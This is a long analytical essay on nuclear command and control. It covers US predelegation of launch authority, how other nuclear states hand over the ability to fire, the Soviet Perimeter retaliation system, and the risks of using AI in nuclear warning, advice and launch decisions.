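On 19 January 1961, the day before Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorizations, which was in the emergency satchel later known as the football (Burr 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). That month Bundy, who was joining Kennedy's staff, warned him that a commander who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative".

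Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that by January 1963 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had decided that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions, and Johnson did so on 26 March. The released papers do not include McNamara's reasons for recommending approval.

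Six months later predelegation became an election issue. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, suggested that local commanders should have authority over small nuclear weapons. Johnson replied that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility for such a decision" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1975). Bundy privately advised Johnson to make a statement about predelegation in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

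### Furtherance

By 1964 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, in a meeting mostly about Vietnam, Johnson's advisers asked him to change them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) lists three changes:

1. Under the old orders, an attack on the United States would bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The response could now go to one of them, and could be limited if the attack was small or accidental.
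2. The response to a conventional attack would be conventional. The existing plan called for a nuclear one.
3. Commanders would receive two documents instead of one. The additional document summarised American nuclear agreements with foreign governments.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous". The military chiefs at the meeting agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

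The first change is puzzling, because the 1959 instructions had already limited retaliation to "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack", and Bundy's 1964 summary mentioned only the Soviet Union. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points to the war plan as a possible explanation. The first unified American plan, from 1960, called for a massive attack on the whole communist bloc. A later version let the president withhold attacks on particular countries, but Furtherance apparently did not tell commanders to spare China. If this is right, a commander could have identified the attacker correctly and still have ordered the destruction of a country that had not taken part in the attack, because the only prepared plans went beyond the limits on the commander's authority.

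The new instructions also included rules for the heads of the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities to pass on their "personal authority" if they died or were otherwise unavailable. These rules made the system harder to decapitate, but they also meant that officers whom the president had not chosen might have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### Succession and devolution

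Predelegation is one of three ways to keep a nuclear force under lawful command if the president dies. Under presidential succession, the whole office passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then cabinet officers in the order Congress created their departments. Feaver and Geers think this could easily be too slow in a nuclear war, which might kill or isolate many of these people at once. Few of them would know enough about the war plans to take over.

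Devolution transfers only command of the armed forces, from the president to the secretary of defense and then through the highest-ranking officers. It should be quicker, but Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders would agree to hand over so much power automatically, or that the Supreme Court would necessarily allow it. Devolution could also create "multiple presidents". If a secretary of defense lost contact, a general took command, and the secretary then regained contact, two people could be giving orders.

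Under predelegation, the commander carries out instructions that the president gave earlier, and nobody takes the president's place. The president can make those instructions as narrow as he or she likes.

Officials have not always distinguished presidential succession from the devolution of nuclear command. At a briefing on Furtherance in March 1964, a White House aide noted that if the military could not reach the president, power would go to the vice president or, if there was none, to Secretary of Defense McNamara. The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy four months earlier, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. Burr observes that the officials were assuming nuclear command would devolve to the secretary of defense, regardless of the law of succession.

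### The case for predelegation

The main argument for predelegation is that it defeats a decapitation strike, because it lets several commanders order retaliation. If each of seven commanders independently had a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack, the probability that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99 percent.

Predelegation also keeps the legal chain of command intact. Without it, a general who retaliated after the president's death would be seizing a power that belonged to somebody else, and crews might rightly refuse to obey. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 1975 that presidents can delegate this power almost without limit. It also concluded that the federal statute requiring presidents to publish delegations of their functions probably could not bind the president as commander in chief. Feaver and Geers, however, write that presidents should have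 published the nuclear delegations and never did.

Predelegation is cheap as well, since written instructions cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack.

In a commentary for the National Security Archive, Burr writes that the instructions also had the benefit of restraining commanders. A general in Europe whose forces were facing destruction could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but could not automatically strike the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack. Without instructions, a commander who had lost contact would have had to improvise. Still, Burr doubts that the Soviet Union would have cooperated in limiting a nuclear war to Europe.

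Predelegation lost some of its deterrent value because it was kept secret. It can deter a decapitation attack only if the enemy suspects that it exists, and Johnson publicly suggested that it did not. Feaver and Geers point out that publishing too much would also help an enemy find ways to defeat the arrangement. But the American government went well beyond hiding the details, and even the people who wrote its top secret studies of whether command would survive an attack could not freely discuss predelegation.

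### An order that nobody can check

Feaver and Geers raise the central objection to predelegation. It is meant for when a commander has lost all contact with political leaders. A coded lock that needs a message from those leaders would then block the launch, so the commander must already hold everything needed for a valid launch order. But this also lets the commander give an identical order when the conditions for predelegation have not been met. The crews would find the order's codes genuine and have no way to check whether Washington has been destroyed or whether the commander tried to call.

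The two-person rule does not help either, because the order would look valid to both officers. That leaves only the commander's integrity and judgement as safeguards. The military invests heavily in ensuring integrity, and Feaver and Geers call the remaining risk tolerable as long as commanders honour the terms of their authority.

The greater worry is probably that an honest commander could misread a crisis, as McNamara feared. This risk grows with the number of commanders. If each of the seven had a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly concluding in a crisis that the conditions were met, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999⁷, or about 0.7 percent. A government could require two commanders to agree, but an attack might also cut communications between them.

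Predelegation instructions are also hard to write, because they must be specific enough to restrain a commander and flexible enough for situations that nobody foresaw. Eisenhower's questions about torpedoes illustrate this difficulty. Civilians may also struggle to take authority back in the middle of a fast-moving war, even if the commander is willing. Feaver and Geers compare the danger to the interlocking mobilisations that preceded the First World War and to the Soviet Dead Hand, a system for semi-automatic retaliation.

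These objections to predelegation carry more weight when a president has other ways to deter a decapitation strike, such as airborne command posts or successors who are kept safe and briefed, and would carry little if there were none. The case for predelegation therefore depends on how well communications and civilian leaders would survive an attack, which has changed since the 1950s.

### Why air defence is the easier case

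An air-defence missile can hit bombers only during the few minutes they are in range, so a commander who waits for permission may lose the chance to fire. Retaliation can often wait longer if the weapons survive. The consequences of a mistake also differ. Feaver and Geers note that air-defence weapons would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, whereas an attack on enemy territory would create great pressure to escalate. In the White House summary, Bundy attributes a similar view to Eisenhower, that the decision was "a very much less serious matter" when the weapons would hit only military forces.

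The distinction is less clear in practice. Lay pointed out that the 1958 draft let commanders defend themselves against all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. With long-range weapons, such defence could amount to retaliation. Air-defence weapons also made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research the National Security Archive presents, suggests that wide deployment and predelegated authority may have made them among the most dangerous nuclear weapons.

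The Cuban missile crisis tested this part of the system in October 1962, when General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, sent anti-aircraft missiles to Florida in case Soviet bombers attacked from Cuba. The rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional warheads. Gerhart cabled the Joint Chiefs that most units with the same missile elsewhere had no conventional warheads, and asked whether the rules overrode his existing authority to use nuclear ones. The chiefs replied that defence around Florida was to be non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to a wider attack. The chiefs could narrow a commander's authority during a crisis, but they had not realised how much the country's air defences depended on nuclear warheads.

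### What the generals said

Several generals claimed, or reportedly received, authority to use nuclear weapons on their own. The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

General Curtis LeMay ran Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s. According to Feaver and Geers, he argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and later believed that he had gained this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft, he would destroy them "before they take off the ground". The released instructions allowed retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States and defence against attacking forces, but not a first strike on bombers at their bases. LeMay's remark is good evidence of what he intended, but it does not show that any president had agreed.

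His successor, General Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs' instructions to Strategic Air Command did give its commander this authority.

General Lauris Norstad, who commanded both NATO and American forces in Europe, reportedly received advance authority during the Cuban missile crisis to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. The report is plausible because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* had already authorised the commander of American forces there to defend them with nuclear weapons. However, Norstad may only have received a reminder of authority he already had.

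NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* reports a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst, that presidential authority had reached some field commanders as low in rank as major. The claim rests on Ellsberg's recollection and conflicts with the documents, which show authority delegated no lower than the commanders of whole armies and fleets. He could still be right about what happened in the field. In his memoir, he writes that the Pacific commander in Hawaii, who regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, passed authority on to subordinates who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. A commander who kept losing contact might well have done this whatever Eisenhower intended, and the instructions were so secret that few people could have noticed the breach.

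### Authority since 1976

Feaver and Geers mention a reported 1976 U.S. plan to revoke some or all of the launch authority that presidents had delegated since the 1950s. No released document shows whether the government carried it out. According to the National Security Archive, Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least into the late 1980s. If so, the government revoked only part of the authority, later restored it, or never revoked it.

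There is even less evidence about later years. Blair wrote in 2020 that the Clinton administration quietly rolled back predelegation in about 1993 but left launch codes in military hands. But when the first documents came out in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of predelegation still existed. The White House declined to comment. Burr raises the possibility that plans to protect the president's successors have replaced predelegation, but the government has not said so.

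In 1975, when Ford was president, the Pentagon told the Congressional Research Service that "only the President can authorize the use of our nuclear weapons". Yet Feaver and Geers write that up to seven commanders held predelegated authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Both statements can be true, because a commander acting under predelegation uses an authorization the president has already given. The public does not know whether any American commander holds such authority today, or under what conditions.

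## When other nuclear states hand over the ability to fire

The United States developed its system for controlling nuclear weapons with a huge budget, thousands of weapons and armed forces that had never attempted a coup. Most other nuclear states have had less money and far fewer weapons, and in Pakistan generals have repeatedly seized power. In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992–93), Feaver proposed a general framework for predicting how such states would control their weapons. He reasoned largely from American experience because reliable data were scarce.

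Feaver expected time pressure to push a state towards delegative control. The pressure is greatest for a state with few weapons, little territory and a nuclear-armed enemy, because one attack might destroy its whole arsenal. He also expected control to depend on relations between civilians and the military, since leaders who trust their officers to obey can let them hold usable weapons, while leaders who fear a coup will keep the weapons to themselves. The framework does not clearly predict which form of control a state will choose when these conditions conflict. Pakistan, for example, borders a stronger nuclear power, which favours delegation, but its history of coups favours assertive control.

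Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested both predictions against India and Pakistan. Time pressure explained little, and the relationship between civil-military relations and control of the weapons was the opposite of the one predicted. Indian officers have never challenged civilian rule, but India's leaders have kept them away from the weapons. Field commanders in Pakistan, where the army has taken power four times, would probably get usable weapons sooner.

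India's leaders may have kept the military obedient partly by denying it the ability to fire nuclear weapons. Arun Prakash, a retired admiral whom Arceneaux interviewed for *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, said civilians feared that access to nuclear weapons would help the military challenge them. In Pakistan the army already controls the weapons, so handing them to army units does not strengthen a rival. Arceneaux (2019) points out in *Beyond the Rubicon* that Feaver's framework assumes civilians are in charge.

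### From whether to when

Narang asks when commanders gain the physical ability to fire nuclear weapons. He argues that the usual question, whether a state delegates, is the wrong one, because every state must eventually give someone in uniform a working weapon to be able to fire one.

In peacetime, Britain gives its crews the ability to fire because it is confident that they will obey. A state with weak communications might do the same because it expects to lose contact with its forces as soon as fighting starts. Narang thinks Pakistan may briefly have been in this position after its 1998 tests, when it fought India at Kargil without a dedicated nuclear command system.

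Other states hand over the ability to fire only in a crisis or very late in a war. Narang places between these two groups the states that would reveal or test a weapon during a war to alarm a powerful friend into helping them. South Africa planned to do this, and Israel reportedly tried something similar in 1973. Such a state might hardly need to involve its military.

Waiting until a crisis to hand over the ability to fire can be riskier than handing it over in peacetime. Suppose a force with usable weapons has a 1 in 10 million chance per day of firing without authorization in peacetime, and a 1 in 100,000 chance per day in a crisis. A year of peacetime delegation then carries a risk of about 0.004 percent, and ten days of crisis delegation a risk of about 0.01 percent. These numbers are invented, but Narang gives a reason to think the daily risk could jump in a crisis: units that have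 seldom handled nuclear weapons would receive them while fearing for their country's survival.

### Soviet forces in Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shows that a commander can have the ability to fire nuclear weapons without the authority to do so. Besides the longer-range missiles that set off the crisis, the Soviet Union had sent about a hundred smaller nuclear warheads to Cuba for use against an invasion. Their commander, General Issa Pliyev, was more than 9,000 kilometres from Moscow. In September the defence ministry had drafted an order allowing him to use these weapons if the Americans landed and he could not reach Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. On 22 October Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without the nuclear warheads, and on 27 October it repeated that he needed its permission to use them.

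Pliyev therefore lacked the authority to fire. But his troops had the warheads and launchers, and the weapons had no locks that required a code from Moscow. Only orders and discipline restrained the troops, and an invasion would have put both under enormous strain.

The American crews hunting four Soviet submarines in the area did not know that each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to surface. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with the crew, helped to calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners doubt that the captain came so close to firing. Either way, Moscow could not have stopped the crew, because it had no contact with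 the submarine at the time.

### Three types of control

Arceneaux distinguishes three types of control by when commanders gain the ability to fire. He keeps the names "delegative" and "assertive" but redefines them on this basis, and adds "conditional" control for states that hand over the ability early in a crisis. To classify a state, he looks at who holds administrative control, how close the weapons are to being assembled, and what locks they have.

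| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders can fire from | Peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
| Administrative control | Dispersed | Central until a crisis begins | Central |
| State of the weapons | Assembled and on their missiles or aircraft | Parts kept apart but close together | Parts kept apart and widely dispersed |
| Locks | Few or none | Crews can bypass them | Extensive |
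| Main danger | Accidental or unauthorised use | Unintended escalation | Decapitation |

Under conditional control, handing over the ability to fire is itself dangerous. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, applies this to Russia, which he thinks would move warheads from central storage to bases early in a crisis. Western governments might take the movement for preparation to strike. If they attacked the weapons first, Russia would have a reason to fire the rest before losing them, and the result could be a nuclear war that neither side intended at the outset.

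Arceneaux explains a state's choice by three conditions, which he considers in order:

1. **A neighbour with much stronger conventional forces.** A state that could quickly lose a conventional war wants to threaten early nuclear use, so its commanders near the front need weapons they can fire. It adopts delegative control if its rulers are secure at home, and conditional control if they also fear a coup, a rebellion or mass protest.
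2. **Threats to the rulers at home.** A state without such a neighbour, but with insecure rulers, adopts assertive control to keep the weapons away from domestic rivals.
3. **The military's independence.** If neither threat is present, the outcome depends on how far the military runs its own affairs. Arceneaux expects officers to prefer delegative control, because it gives them more freedom and makes operations easier to plan. An independent military gets its way, and a closely supervised one does not.

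This ordering resolves the conflict in Feaver's framework. It also replaces his concern about a nuclear first strike with one about conventional defeat, which Arceneaux considers the more important threat for these states.

### Britain

Britain delegated the ability to fire before it had missile submarines. In the 1950s and 1960s its air force held complete nuclear bombs without electronic locks, and commanders could send bombers into the air before the prime minister had authorised an attack. A review in the early 1960s confirmed that the authority to order an attack belonged to the prime minister, but left the air force physically able to attack if political leaders were dead or out of reach.

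Submarines have carried the British deterrent since 1969. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which stays in a safe on each submarine and tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letters are secret, but according to a Swedish study that Arceneaux cites, the options are for commanders to come under American command, sail to Australia if it still exists, strike the capital of the attacking country, or use their own judgement.

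The British prime minister's letter deals only with the authority to fire. The submarine's crew already has the ability, so a letter telling it not to retaliate would work only if the crew obeyed. Britain turned down American coded locks, and its defence ministry argued in 2007 that they were not relevant to submarines because a launch needs so many people to act together.

Arceneaux attributes this system to the independence of the British military, which had a large part in designing nuclear procedures from the late 1940s. Another possible explanation, as in the American case, is that submarines are hard to reach by radio. That doesn't explain why the bombers were also unlocked, which supports Arceneaux's view. However, time pressure may have contributed, since Britain expected only about four minutes' warning of a missile attack.

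### Pakistan

Pakistan's prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which sets nuclear policy, but the army runs the arsenal in practice. In peacetime Pakistan appears to store the nuclear cores apart from the detonators, and the warheads apart from the missiles. Analysts think the parts are within ten kilometres of each other, and may be at the same site, so units could assemble the weapons quickly.

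Pakistan refused American locks for its nuclear weapons because it feared they would contain a hidden means of disabling them, and it has built its own, which use twelve-character codes. Technical teams at the bases can probably bypass these locks. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the nuclear command, has written that units must be "capable of launch even if orders from the NCA are not received".

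The pressure to hand over weapons early is greatest for Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile that Pakistan developed to stop an Indian armoured attack. Invading forces can capture a missile near the front within hours, and India might jam or destroy its links to headquarters. India had been planning quick, limited invasions that it hoped would stay below the nuclear threshold. Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear organisation until 2013, said in 2015 that Nasr was meant to close this gap in Pakistan's deterrence.

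Narang concludes that Pakistan may have "not one 'redline' but ten", one for every brigadier with a Nasr battery. He infers this from the weapon's purpose and from what retired officers have said, but allows that Pakistan might keep the batteries in secure places until well into a war. The danger could also help Pakistan deter India, which has more reason to hesitate if it doubts that Pakistan's leaders could restrain their commanders.

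In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and India struck Pakistani air bases. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then said that none had taken place. There is no public evidence that Pakistan gave field units usable nuclear weapons. The conflict provides little evidence about Nasr, because India did not launch a ground invasion.

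That November, Pakistan amended its constitution to create the post of commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The change strengthens the army's formal control over the arsenal, but does not show when a battery commander would gain the ability to fire.

### India

At least until the mid-2000s, India kept its nuclear weapons in pieces held by different organisations. Its atomic energy department held the nuclear cores, a defence research agency held the other warhead components, and the military held the missiles and aircraft, so no organisation could use a weapon without the others. The prime minister's office had to give separate approval for arming the weapons, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles and releasing them to the military.

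New hardware is removing some of these barriers. India increasingly stores missiles in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, and its missile submarines rely entirely on such weapons. Indian officials and retired officers told Arceneaux that coded locks and strict procedures would preserve civilian control. These sources are well informed but have an interest in reassuring people. Narang is less sure, and suggests that India may hand over the ability to fire when a submarine leaves port but keep its land missiles under tight control. As India stores fewer warheads apart from their missiles, civilian control depends more on the quality of its locks, and the details are secret.

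### China

China has been the clearest example of late delegation. It stored most warheads at a central depot away from their missiles. Its nuclear forces needed approval from the chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, for each step towards readiness. Missile units practised attaching and launching warheads under the conditions they would face after a nuclear attack. China was willing to absorb such an attack before retaliating, which made its promise not to use nuclear weapons first more believable. But it also meant its retaliation depended on its command system surviving.

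Arceneaux still classified China as assertive in 2023, but its forces have been changing. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, and described Chinese work toward launching a counterstrike on warning of an attack. A country that plans to launch within minutes cannot fetch warheads from a distant depot first. China can therefore reasonably be expected to keep more warheads on missiles in peacetime, but locks could still prevent crews from firing without a code from the centre.

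### North Korea

North Korea's law of September 2022 gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons". It allows first use in several situations, including when an attack on the leadership or the nuclear forces appears imminent. It also provides for an immediate, automatic strike under a predetermined plan if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out this strike.

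Arceneaux infers that North Korea has conditional control. The party's military committee probably holds the warheads in peacetime, and there is no evidence that they have coded locks. Kim has strong reasons to hand them over to the military early in a crisis, because American and South Korean forces might kill him or cut his communications. But North Korea's nuclear law shows only how the government wants others to think its forces would behave, and nobody outside the country has seen such a handover. Kim might also fear his own generals enough to delay it, even at the risk of losing the weapons.

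### How well the explanation fits

Arceneaux reports that his theory correctly predicts seven of eight cases. He apparently counts France during and after the Cold War as two cases and leaves out North Korea for lack of data. The exception is Israel. Its military is independent and its rulers are secure, so the theory predicts delegative control, but the little available evidence suggests that civilians keep firm control of the weapons.

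South Africa is perhaps the best evidence for Arceneaux's theory. The white-minority government trusted its generals and depended on them, so Feaver's framework would predict delegation, but the government kept its few bombs under tight political control. In the late 1980s the military asked for warheads for ballistic missiles, and for fourteen bombs of the existing type instead of seven. President P. W. Botha refused. Arceneaux attributes the tight control to the government's fear for its survival at home.

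Other cases reveal less about the causes. The theory predicts delegative control for Britain whether or not one thinks the Soviet army threatened it directly, so the arrangements on its submarines don't show which cause was at work. Guessing "assertive" every time would also have been right in four of the eight cases. Much of this history was available when Arceneaux built the theory, so seven successes out of eight are weaker evidence than seven successful forecasts would be. North Korea is a better test, but so far only its peacetime arrangements are even partly known.

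According to NDU Press (2024), a later chapter by Feaver and Arceneaux concludes that these states decide whether to delegate control based on their own strategies, threats and domestic politics, rather than following the path of the Cold War powers.

### Are small arsenals easier to control?

In a 1997 article, *Less is More*, Jordan Seng argued that new nuclear states might avoid much of the always/never dilemma. A state with a few dozen weapons has fewer to guard and can hide them by simple means. If an enemy cannot be sure of finding them all, the state can keep control at the centre and does not need to give commanders the ability to fire at short notice.

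Feaver replied the same year that leaders may not trust concealment. Israel and the United States had attacked Iraqi nuclear facilities, so a new nuclear state could reasonably fear a strike on its own weapons, including a conventional one. Its leaders might then delegate to make sure some weapons could be used. Feaver also expected new nuclear states to have technical trouble building reliable command systems and to experience near misses like the superpowers' own.

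Both arguments have some force. If each weapon carries the same small risk of an accident, an arsenal of 50 has about a hundredth of the risk of an arsenal of 5,000. The small arsenal loses this advantage only if each of its weapons is about a hundred times as likely to have an accident as each weapon in the large one. But small arsenals are easier to destroy. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each weapon independently, at least one of 100 weapons will almost certainly survive. With ten weapons, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A government facing those odds may decide that it cannot delay handing over the ability to fire.

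The disagreement is therefore largely about how confident leaders are that their weapons would survive. India and China accepted slow retaliation for decades with fairly small arsenals, which supports Seng. Pakistan also keeps its weapons apart in peacetime, but it plans to use them against an invading army, which gives it a reason to delegate even if the weapons are well hidden.

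## Automatic retaliation and AI in nuclear command

A government that fears a decapitating strike but does not want to leave the decision to retaliate to its officers alone can give part of that decision to a machine. The Soviet Union did this in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Western writers usually call it Dead Hand.

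### How Perimeter works

Published accounts agree on most of the sequence. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports the early steps as described by Valery Yarynich, who helped build the system. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter on Soviet and Russian command, describes the last step.

1. Leaders switch the system on in a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
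3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership.
4. If it cannot, the power to launch passes to a small team of duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Special rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

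In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed a test of the system from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated it. On 13 November 1984 the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow region. The station passed a launch order to a rocket at a test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like a routine test.

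The general staff normally withheld part of the unlocking code so that nobody at a lower level could launch, and its message supplied that part. Control was therefore assertive until the message went out and delegative afterwards. Blair compares this with American predelegation, which had "less technical gadgetry" but gave launch authority to more people. Perimeter was stricter in one respect, because it required evidence of a nuclear explosion as well as silence. The American instructions of 1959 apparently let a commander infer an attack from silence alone.

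### What the people in the bunker decide

The main dispute is over how much the duty officers decide. In Blair's 1993 account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the apparatus does everything else, including composing the launch order. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the rockets launch only on a human order. The system's designers had planned a mode in which the rockets would launch unless somebody cancelled within a set time, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it might have been impossible to stop.

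David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, also told ABC News that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. He calls that version Dead Hand, which may explain some of the confusion.

A fully automatic system was therefore probably never in service. But the accounts are not independent, since the chapter relies heavily on Blair's later work and on Yarynich, and according to its notes there is "almost no information" about Russian command. The accounts also do not establish whether the officers could refuse to launch if they doubted the signals. Officers who could only work through a checklist would be a much weaker safeguard.

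Little is certain about Perimeter today. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that artificial intelligence software runs at the system's centre, but calls it unconfirmed.

### Less pressure to launch, and a new way to launch by mistake

A leader warned of a missile attack can launch on warning, before the missiles land, or wait to see whether the warning is real. Waiting is dangerous if the attack might kill everyone who could order retaliation. Perimeter makes waiting less dangerous. Hoffman described the leader's reasoning to ABC News: "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might otherwise launch too early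 (reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*).

The secrecy around Perimeter gives this explanation some support. A system the United States did not know about could not deter an American attack, but it could reassure Soviet leaders. But the Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, and people who helped build such a system have an obvious reason to describe it as a safety measure.

Perimeter also protects only the order to retaliate, not the missiles. In an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, says Russia could launch only the missiles that survived the first attack and would have little left. Even with Perimeter, a leader who expects to lose most of the missiles has a reason to fire early.

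The system also adds a new way for nuclear weapons to be used by mistake. An accident with one of the country's own warheads could set off the explosion sensors and cut communications at the same time, even though nobody had attacked. Blair thinks the risk of an accidental launch is impossible to know but clearly rises in a crisis, when leaders would switch the system on.

Whether Perimeter makes mistaken use more or less likely overall depends on the sizes of these effects. Take some made-up figures for a single crisis:

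- There is a 1 percent chance of a convincing false alarm. Leaders without Perimeter launch on 10 percent of such alarms, and leaders with it on 2 percent. The risk from false alarms falls from 0.10 percent to 0.02 percent.
- There is a 0.1 percent chance that the sensors and the contact check both wrongly point to an attack. If the duty officers then launch half the time, this adds 0.05 percent.

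The total risk is 0.07 percent with Perimeter and 0.10 percent without it. If the system launched automatically, the second risk would be the full 0.10 percent and the total would rise to 0.12 percent. On these figures, Perimeter makes the world safer only because the people in the bunker might refuse to launch.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Unlike Perimeter, which followed fixed rules that engineers had written, modern AI systems learn patterns from data. A military could use them for launch and for other tasks.

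| Use of AI | Effect on "always" | Effect on "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Could detect a real attack sooner, or miss an unfamiliar one | Could filter out false alarms, or produce new ones |
| Planning | Could give leaders workable options faster | Mostly indirect, through flawed plans that hit the wrong targets |
| Advice | Could save time, or lead to a fatal delay | Could persuade a leader to launch by mistake |
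| Communications | Could find faults and keep messages moving | Could help to block forged orders, or let one through if hacked |
| Launch | Retaliation no longer depends on leaders surviving | Nobody is left who could refuse |

Warning was especially important in the Soviet design because the leader could not issue a launch order until the warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, officers would have had to generate that signal by hand, so the leader could not order one alone. A fault that suppressed the signal could therefore block a proper order, and a fault that produced a false signal would let the leader order a launch when there was no attack.

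AI might make attack warnings more accurate by processing more information. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that this would help less against an adversary with a small arsenal, because there would be less data to process. Hardly any data from real nuclear wars exists to train such a system.

For now, the American military is apparently in no hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that these operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention one nuclear use already under way, in cybersecurity for the command system. This could serve both "always" and "never", because an intruder might try either to block a real order or to start a war with a false one.

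### Trusting the machine too much

Governments often promise to keep a human in charge of the launch decision. That protects against a machine launching on its own, but a person could still launch because a machine was wrong. One reason this could happen is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and stop questioning it.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and did not report the attack to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next person in his position might simply believe the system's warning.

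Some designers have considered human judgement less reliable than automatic systems. Ryabikhin describes a visual channel planned for the Soviet warning satellites, which would have let operators assess the situation alongside the automatic channel. The Soviet Union later dropped the visual channel. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and could be swayed by their emotions. This argument is reasonable for average performance, but an operator is most useful in the rare cases that the designers did not foresee, such as Petrov's.

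A more accurate warning system can lead operators to believe more false alarms if they also trust it more. If an old system produces ten false alarms in a decade and operators believe 5 percent of them, they believe half a false alarm on average. If a new system produces only two but operators believe 50 percent, they believe one on average, twice as many as before. Like a second key-holder, a human who checks the machine adds safety only to the extent that the human's errors are independent of the machine's.

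The locks and procedures described earlier would not help here, because a president who acts on mistaken advice still gives a proper order.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that people will become better at judging when to trust AI as they gain experience with it. But nuclear crises are rare, so officers would have to gain that experience in exercises or other work, where mistakes do far less harm and the pressure is different. Giving leaders some evidence that the AI has not processed would be a more dependable safeguard.

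### Can automation make a threat more effective?

Perimeter was defensive, but a government could also automate its weapons to threaten others. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) starts from the fact that a threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer would carry out the threat regardless, unless someone programmed it to take retaliation into account. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer is therefore like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. The threat is strongest if the leader cannot easily regain control of the decision, whereas most people want AI systems that humans can easily override.

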